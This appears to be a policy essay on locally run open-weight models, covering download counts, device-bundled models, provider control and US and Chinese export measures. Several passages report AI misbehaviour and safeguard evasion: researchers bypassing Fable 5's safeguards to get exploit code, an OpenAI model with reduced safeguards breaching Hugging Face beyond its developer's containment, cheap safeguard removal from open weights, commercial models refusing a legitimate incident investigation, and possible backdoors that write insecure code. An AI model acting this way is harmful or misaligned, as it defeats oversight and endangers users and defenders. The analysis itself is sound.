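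The evidence about Nvidia and Vulkan has the same problem. Code that makes Nvidia's cards faster doesn't necessarily make AMD's cards slower. To find out whether Nvidia has changed the shared code to favor its own hardware to other companies' disadvantage, someone would have to run the same models on rival chips before and after the changes.

For now, Hugging Face seems to have a lot of influence over defaults and early support, but much less power to stop anyone from running a model. Lee and colleagues agree that the company hasn't prevented openness. A refusal to support a rival site, or a long delay in accepting code for a competitor's model, would be better evidence of control.

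The move also has benefits. Willison hopes that closer ties between transformers and llama.cpp will let new models work in both from the start. The team also needed steady funding. The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross had backed Gerganov's company in 2023, but their money wasn't enough to maintain the software indefinitely. Lee and colleagues suggest that the US government fund such maintenance, as the National Science Foundation already does for other open-source software. Public funding would also make it easier for volunteers to start a credible copy of the project.

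### What download counts can show

Hugging Face published figures on model use in August 2026. The table combines download counts from The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* and Fortune (2026) with derivative counts that Constellation Research quotes. A derivative is a model made from another model, for example by fine-tuning or quantizing it.

| Developer | Downloads in 2026 | Derivative models |
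|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 million | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 million | about 58,000 |

Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives for its Qwen models. Its download figure is 47% higher than Hugging Face's, and its derivative figure is about twice as high. Alibaba may be including activity on other sites, such as its own, ModelScope. Qwen is well ahead by either company's count. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's autumn figures, reports that Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by the end of November.

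None of these numbers measures how many people use a model. A server that fetches the same model every morning can produce hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and copies it to 5,000 laptops produces one. The count also excludes API use and models that people get from other sites.

The most extreme example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model that turns text into numbers for uses such as search. The AI Wire reports that it was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, or about 7.3 million times a day. At that rate, it takes about four hours to match the 1.25 million downloads Muse Glimmer had in total by the end of November. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads on Hugging Face, but many of those are probably servers fetching components for other software, so the figure may overstate local use. No model published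 in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August.

Counts of derivatives have a similar problem. If all 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models count as derivatives, nearly a fifth of the total are the same models in another format. About one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September also came from a program that identified itself as an AI agent, according to 凤凰网.

The growth of GGUF files is better evidence of interest in running models locally. The number of repositories that declare this format grew by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, while the number that declare transformers grew by 16%. But these counts don't measure how much people use the files, and some of the files hold models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters, which no laptop can run.

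Researchers can improve on raw download counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses a more precise count than the one Hugging Face displays, and Lambert and Brand (2026) combined downloads with derivative models, use through hosting companies and test scores. A developer could use the same methods to gauge its laptop model's popularity, but it would still need a survey, or data that users agree to share, to count the people who run it at home.

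### Models that come with the phone or computer

Apple, Google and Microsoft can skip most of these steps by installing their own closed models on people's devices. Apple has an on-device model with about 3 billion parameters, Google has Gemini Nano, and Microsoft has Phi Silica. Each company chooses the model, adapts it to a few known chips and delivers it through the operating system or, for some copies of Gemini Nano, the Chrome browser.

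| | Apple | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | iPhone 15 Pro, all iPhone 16 models and later iPhones, Macs and iPads with M-series chips | recent high-end Android phones, Chrome on capable computers | Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated AI chip |
| How it is updated | Apple's system software | an Android system service, or Chrome | Windows Update |
| Who can build on it | app developers, through Apple's tools | app and web developers, through Google's tools | Windows developers, through Microsoft's tools |

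The owner of the device has much less choice. People can generally turn the AI features off, and on some devices they can delete the model, but they can't replace it with Qwen and keep the same built-in features. They also can't keep an old version indefinitely while updating everything else, whereas someone who runs Qwen3.8-27B in Ollama can keep the same file for ten years. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini, and iPhone owners had no say in that decision.

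The maker saves money because the customer's device does the computing. Suppose a company has 500 million devices, and each makes 20 short requests a day, each with 1,000 tokens in and 200 out. That comes to 12 trillion tokens a day. If serving them from a data centre cost about 8 cents per million, half of GPT-6 Luna's average price, the bill would be roughly $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. With local use, the company avoids that bill, while each customer pays for a little electricity and loses some battery life.

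The maker can also advertise features that work offline and keep personal data on the device, and customers whose phones are too old to run them have a reason to upgrade. App developers benefit too. If five apps each came with their own 3B model at 4 bits, the models would take up 7.5 GB, while one shared system model takes up 1.5 GB. Developers also don't have to pay for tokens, so a preinstalled model can take simple work away from token sellers, just as an open-weight model can.

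Preinstalled models almost certainly reach far more people than downloaded ones. Apple said in January 2026 that it had more than 2.5 billion active devices. Many are too old to run its model, but if just one in ten could, that would be 250 million devices, 200 times Muse Glimmer's download count. This is a guess at how many people have the model, and many of them may never use it. A 3B model is best at jobs such as summarising a message or rewriting a paragraph, so people who want a local model for coding still need to download something larger.

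### Signs that a release is failing

A model with a new design needs new code in the runtime, and llama.cpp supported 104 model families by March 2026. If that code isn't ready on release day, people who try the model and get an error may not come back when it works. The developer can also miss most of the attention. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, got nearly 19,000 likes on Hugging Face in under three months, more than 13,000 of them in the first month.

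Partial support can do more damage than none, because the model runs but gives poor answers. The converted file might mark the start and end of each message wrongly, or the user might not know that the part that handles images comes in a separate file. Users will often blame the model, so early complaints about garbled or endless answers are worth checking against the original weights.

Lee and colleagues propose requiring developers of models above a certain size to supply conversion scripts and a tested way to run the model on at least one kind of chip other than Nvidia's. Developers of laptop models have good reason to do this even without such a rule, since many of their intended users have Macs.

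A model can also need more memory than its intended users have on their machines. At 4 bits, Qwen3-32B doesn't fit on a 16 GB laptop, and on a 24 GB machine it leaves about 4 GB for the conversation, the operating system and everything else. A developer that says only that its model "runs on a laptop" will get complaints from people whose computers freeze. It would do better to give the size of the recommended file and the memory needed for a conversation of a stated length.

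Unclear licences deter mainly companies. A converted copy has its own page on Hugging Face, and the person who uploaded it may have labelled the licence wrongly or left it out. The model family's name doesn't identify the licence either, since the small and large Qwen3.8 models have different ones. A company's lawyers would have to trace the copy to the original model and read its licence. If that takes more than a few minutes, they may tell the engineers to use Gemma or Glimmer instead.

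## Working out who controls a capability once it runs locally

A company that downloads Qwen3.8-27B controls its copy in ways that no customer of a hosted model can, but it still depends on Alibaba for the next version. One way to see who controls what is to compare the same task under both arrangements. Suppose a small law firm summarises contracts, once with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through an API and once with Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop. For each arrangement, the firm answers each of the six questions in this table with the name of a person or company. It then works out what it could do if that person or company acted against its interests, and how long its response would take.

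| Question | Claude Fable 5 through the API | Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can raise the price? | Anthropic | nobody, for this copy | Google scheduled the price of Gemini 4 Argon to double on December 1 |
| Who can withdraw access? | Anthropic, or a government that gives it an order | nobody, from a distance | Fable 5 was offline from June 12 to July 1 |
| Who can change the model's behaviour? | Anthropic | the firm | Anthropic weakened some of Fable 5's answers without telling users |
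| Who can see the data? | Anthropic, which kept it for 30 days at launch | the firm, if its other software is secure | Hugging Face analysed an attack without sending the records to anyone |
| Who sets the rules of use? | Anthropic and the law | the licence and the law | Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over military uses of Claude |
| Who decides whether a better version appears? | Anthropic | Alibaba, if China's government lets it | China proposed export controls on its largest models |

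The third row is the hardest for an API customer to check. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, Anthropic deliberately weakened its answers to some requests for help with AI research, and users couldn't tell, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A team developing its own models would run into the limit far more often than a law firm, which would probably never notice it. Two days later Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

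A Qwen user can rule out this kind of change by comparing the file's checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, with the one from when it was downloaded. If they match, nobody has altered the weights. But the checksum doesn't show what Alibaba trained the model to do before publishing it.

The data row has an exception too, since a local model that uses a search tool sends its queries over the internet. An insecure laptop can leak contracts as easily as a careless provider can.

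A provider's control over how its model is used can protect people other than the customer. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Anthropic could insist on its limits because it had kept the weights. Alibaba couldn't enforce such limits on an army that had downloaded Qwen3.8-27B, and the model's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't contain any.

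A provider can also use its control in ways customers like. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it improved the model, cut costs for some users, adjusted its safety measures and added privacy protections for businesses, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). API customers got these changes without buying or installing anything, whereas someone running a model on a laptop has to find out that a better one exists, test it and switch.

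Many people use open weights through a hosting company, which puts them in between. The host has much the same powers as any other API provider, but customers can switch to another host that offers the same model or run it on their own machines. A closed on-device model is also in between, because it keeps data on the phone but leaves Apple or Google in control in most of the other rows.

### The Fable 5 interruption

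On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for vetted cybersecurity partners. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

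The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but others objected too. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter against the order within three days, according to The Next Web.

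The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. The classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic tells users when a request is flagged and sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers therefore got somewhat worse help with ordinary programming from a product with the same name.

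The interruption showed how quickly a government can act through a provider, and how an order aimed at some users can cut off all of them. It may not have been an isolated case. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But the same central control let Anthropic block the Amazon technique for every user at once. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, neither the order nor the fix would have affected existing copies.

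For most customers this is only a modest argument for keeping a local model, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed online. Suppose an interruption costs the law firm $1,000 a day, and the firm expects one like this every five years. If it can switch to another hosted model in two days, the expected cost is $400 a year. A $2,000 laptop that lasts three years costs $667 a year, so it isn't worth buying as insurance. If the firm's contracts or regulators rule out other providers and it loses all 19 days, the expected cost is $3,800 a year and the laptop is well worth buying. That assumes a 27B model can do the work, and no laptop model could have replaced Fable 5 for customers who really needed it.

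Other developers saw a chance to sell independence. The Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released its large model GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence the day after the shutdown and advertised that customers could run it anywhere. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese developer Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats all three announcements as responses to American policy. Z.ai must have started training GLM-5.2 before the shutdown, so the shutdown better explains how the company advertised the model than why it built it.

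### Hugging Face turns to a Chinese model

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems and took thousands of separate actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's staff first gave the attack records to commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings quotes a later Hugging Face post that names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

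The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials in it left the company. Z.ai couldn't see the work, refuse it or switch the model off. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

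This is good evidence for running open weights, but weaker evidence for laptop models, because GLM-5.2 is far too big to run on a laptop. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether Qwen3.6-27B would be enough for victims without a big server. Another recommended running GLM-5.2 on four of Nvidia's small desktop machines instead, which didn't settle whether the smaller model would be enough. A small company could test this fairly cheaply by giving a 27B model the records of an old, solved incident and comparing the results.

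The attacker turned out to be a closed developer's own system. OpenAI said on July 21 that the breach came from GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, whose safeguards it had intentionally reduced for a test (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI held the weights, set the rules and could have switched the models off, but it failed to contain them. The table shows who has the power to act, but that party may not notice in time that it should.

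### From Kimi K3 to the rules in force by December

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as a laptop model. Within a day it had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a popular coding leaderboard, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Moonshot published the weights on July 27.

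In the days between, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation but condemned covert, large-scale copying of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies, would be "on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that Kratsios's distinction would let the government punish Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general.

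Moonshot denies the accusation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Nathan Lambert's objection that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. The dates support him, since only 37 days separated the two releases and Fable 5 was offline for about half of that time. The dates don't rule out distillation from earlier Claude models, which would be a different accusation.

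Officials discussed options that went well beyond punishing Moonshot. Just Security lists a national emergency declaration, a ban in government systems, disclosure requirements, warning letters and "export controls" on what American companies import. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising the *New York Times*, adds a possible ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The industry objected, most visibly in its July letter defending open weights, and the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

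On July 24, the date of that letter, the Department of Homeland Security issued an order against DeepSeek, though the public notice came only on October 20. Federal civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, including third-party products built with them. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) explains that agencies can ask for exceptions and that the order doesn't cover national security systems. The order doesn't mention Alibaba or Moonshot, and private companies can still use DeepSeek.

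China also moved towards restrictions. Its draft export rules of October 16 cover 23 AI technologies and were open for public comment until November 15. According to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026), the rules could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain leading capabilities. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are above that size. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the rules would exempt API access and technology already in the public domain. China could therefore still allow API access to a model to be sold abroad while barring downloads of its weights.

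This is roughly where things stood in early December:

| Kind of measure | Adopted | Only proposed or threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | removal of DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies | wider bans on Chinese models in government |
| Private American use of Chinese weights | no general ban | sanctions, a ban on cloud hosting, disclosure rules |
| American export controls on models | imposed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12; lifted from both on June 30 | — |
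| Chinese export controls on models | registration of certain technology transfers, from October 16 | licences for the largest or most capable models |
| Safety testing | voluntary testing with the US government | mandatory tests before release |
| Distillation | public accusations and warnings | sanctions and new penalties |

Voluntary testing can cover Chinese models too, because a government can test published weights without asking the developer. By July 23, a week after K3's release, British and American testers had found its hacking ability significantly below that of other leading models.

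The US government appears to have imposed no penalty for distillation so far. A House bill, H.R. 8283, would punish foreign companies that copy American models this way, but Congress doesn't seem to have passed it. In a November 20 joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) still recommended that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction".

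### What a government can reach after publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". Which chokepoints work depends heavily on the model's size. At 4 bits per weight, K3's weights take up 1.4 TB and need eighteen data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each just to hold them, while a 27B model takes about 13.5 GB and fits on a USB stick.

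| Where a government can act | Kimi K3 | A 27B laptop model |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts and cloud companies | reaches most users, because few own enough hardware | removes some download pages, but not existing copies |
| Firms that use the model | works on firms that obey the law or face inspection | the same, but hidden use is easier |
| Chips | limits how many organisations can run it | has little effect, because ordinary computers are enough |
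| The next training run | can stop a developer from training or publishing it | the same, but many more developers could train a replacement |

A ban on American cloud companies hosting K3 would therefore have been a serious restriction, but the same ban applied to Qwen3.8-27B would mostly have inconvenienced people who hadn't downloaded it yet. At 100 megabits a second, the 13.5 GB file takes 18 minutes to download, so even a short warning would give many of them time to get a copy.

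Firms are the easiest users to reach, since they have contracts, auditors and something to lose. The House committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. But the committees found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. A disclosure rule would work only if each company in the supply chain knew which model was in the product it had bought.

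Chip controls take effect before a model is released, by making large training runs slower or more expensive. They limit small models much less, because a developer that already has a good large model can distill a 30B one from it with comparatively little equipment. So for anyone worried about laptop models, the most useful time to act is the next training run, since a government that waits until publication has already lost most of its influence.

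### Exports and free speech

The June order treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as an export, although the weights never left Anthropic's control. Publishing weights looks more like an ordinary export, since anyone abroad can download the file, but American export rules have generally not restricted published technology. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting weights exempted published models because officials judged that the benefits of publication then outweighed the risks. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule.

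A law that required permission before publication would also raise a free-speech question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to weights, since nobody can learn much from reading 27 billion numbers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the legal status of weights unclear and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

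In other areas, such protections have included clear criteria, a deadline for the official's decision and quick court review. They would matter most to a developer like Ai2, which publishes checkpoints so that other researchers can study them. A company that distributes a finished product probably has a weaker claim to be expressing anything. Rules about what the government buys for its own offices raise much less of a problem, which may be one reason they came first.

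### Whether local models spread power

Supporters of open weights argue that they take power away from a few large companies. Brookings warns of an "overconcentration of power" if a handful of closed providers dominate American AI, because those companies could then shape the rules to keep competitors out. Open weights gave Rio de Janeiro's city government, which could never have trained a model like Qwen from scratch, its own version that no provider can take away. Zuckerberg made a similar argument about a balance of power in his August essay.

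Rio decides how to use its model, but Alibaba decided what to train and will decide whether to publish a successor (last row of the first table). Open weights give people control of a finished model, but control of the next one stays with whoever can pay for it. Running a large model also takes money. Scientific American reports that even Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within three days of unveiling K3. A city that downloads K3 will therefore struggle to do much with it.

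This reply is much stronger for K3 than for a laptop model. The chip time Ai2 used to train Olmo 3 Think 32B cost about $2.75 million at rental prices, which a university consortium or a small country could afford. Google, Meta, Thinking Machines and OpenAI have also published laptop-sized models. A user who is unhappy with one developer can switch to another, so none of them has much power over that user. But their best small models depend on distillation from large ones, which far fewer organisations can train.

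Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that Microsoft's chief executive described Linux in similar terms in 2000. He was wrong about Linux, but the comparison is limited because thousands of people can each write a little of an operating system in their spare time, while somebody has to pay for a large training run all at once.

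### Dangerous abilities spread too

Spreading power also gives it to people who will misuse it. Some of the most worrying evidence is in the House Homeland Security Committee's report. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The report says that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. It also cites public reports that the attackers who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn used an open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model.

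Two months earlier, the British and American test of K3 had seemed reassuring. A test result for one open-weight model is therefore weak evidence about the next, and a policy based on how far Chinese models lagged in July would have been out of date by September.

The Atlantic Council replies that the risks don't divide neatly between open and closed models, or between American and Chinese ones. The Hugging Face attacker was a closed American system, and an open Chinese model helped investigate it. That is a fair answer to the claim that banning Chinese weights would make American networks safe, but it doesn't address the narrower worry that nobody can turn off every copy of Zhipu's models, as OpenAI could with its own once it found the problem.

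These examples matter to developers of small models even though none involved a model known to run on a laptop. Distillation can transfer abilities from a large model to a small one, so a model that needs a server room now may have a laptop-sized version within a year or two.

### Whether Chinese weights create dependence

The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecom equipment. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. CNAS (2026) argues that wide use of Chinese AI gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if Beijing takes no action. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that uncritical use of Chinese weights would only replace one dependence with another.

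The comparison with Huawei only partly fits a laptop model. Telecom equipment needs parts and maintenance from its maker, but a copy of Qwen3.8-27B works without help from Alibaba. Replacing it can also be cheap. Singapore's developers adapted Google's Gemma to Southeast Asian languages with about $2,700 worth of chip time. A government that had done the same with Qwen could repeat the work on Gemma for a similar amount, plus a larger sum for salaries, as long as it had kept its training text and tests.

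A model is harder to replace when it is built into other products. The committees say replacing it can take months, and a company that doesn't know it uses Qwen can't plan to replace it. A company that sells access to K3 may also need Moonshot's agreement to keep doing so as it grows.

Hidden behaviour is a better reason for caution than the risk of losing access. The committees warn that Chinese models' security properties can differ in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. For example, a developer could train a model to write subtly insecure code for certain users. Running the model offline would stop it from sending data to the developer, but the code would still be insecure. An American developer could do the same, and an American laptop user would find it just as hard to detect. Fully open models such as Olmo offer some protection because outsiders can search the training text, but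 few users have time to do so.

### If the publishers stop

The other danger is that Chinese developers stop publishing their weights. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), CNAS researcher Vivek Chilukuri discusses what this would mean for other countries' control over their AI. He treats China's draft export rules as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. Training costs could also lead developers to stop. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an April report that some Chinese laboratories had begun keeping their latest weights private because they couldn't afford to train expensive models and then give them away.

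Users would keep everything they had already downloaded, but its value would fall. A frozen model contains no information about events after its training, and search tools only partly make up for this. It also falls behind the models that other people use, which is a particular problem in security. GLM-5.2 was only about a month old when Hugging Face needed it. An organisation defending itself in 2028 with a 2026 model would face attackers with much better tools, including hosted ones.

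API sellers would probably cut their prices more slowly if they had no new free models to compete against, so people who never download a model would notice too.

China's draft poses less risk to laptop users than to users of large models. A 27B model is far below the 2-trillion-parameter threshold, although the clause on leading capabilities could still cover an unusually strong one. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect the Chinese government to let developers release basic models freely, but to review the most advanced ones and keep the most sensitive ones in the country. If they are right, Alibaba could keep publishing small Qwen models even after it stopped publishing large ones. American companies already publish several good alternatives to the small Qwen models, but far fewer models as large as K3.

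A company that depends on a local model can prepare for this without knowing what Beijing or Alibaba will do. It can save the weights, the licence, a working version of the runtime and its fine-tuning examples. It should also keep a set of tests drawn from its own work and run them every few months on another developer's model. The law firm from the first table might spend an afternoon running fifty old contracts through Gemma to see whether the summaries are good enough for it to switch when it needs to. If they aren't, the firm depends on Alibaba more than it thought.
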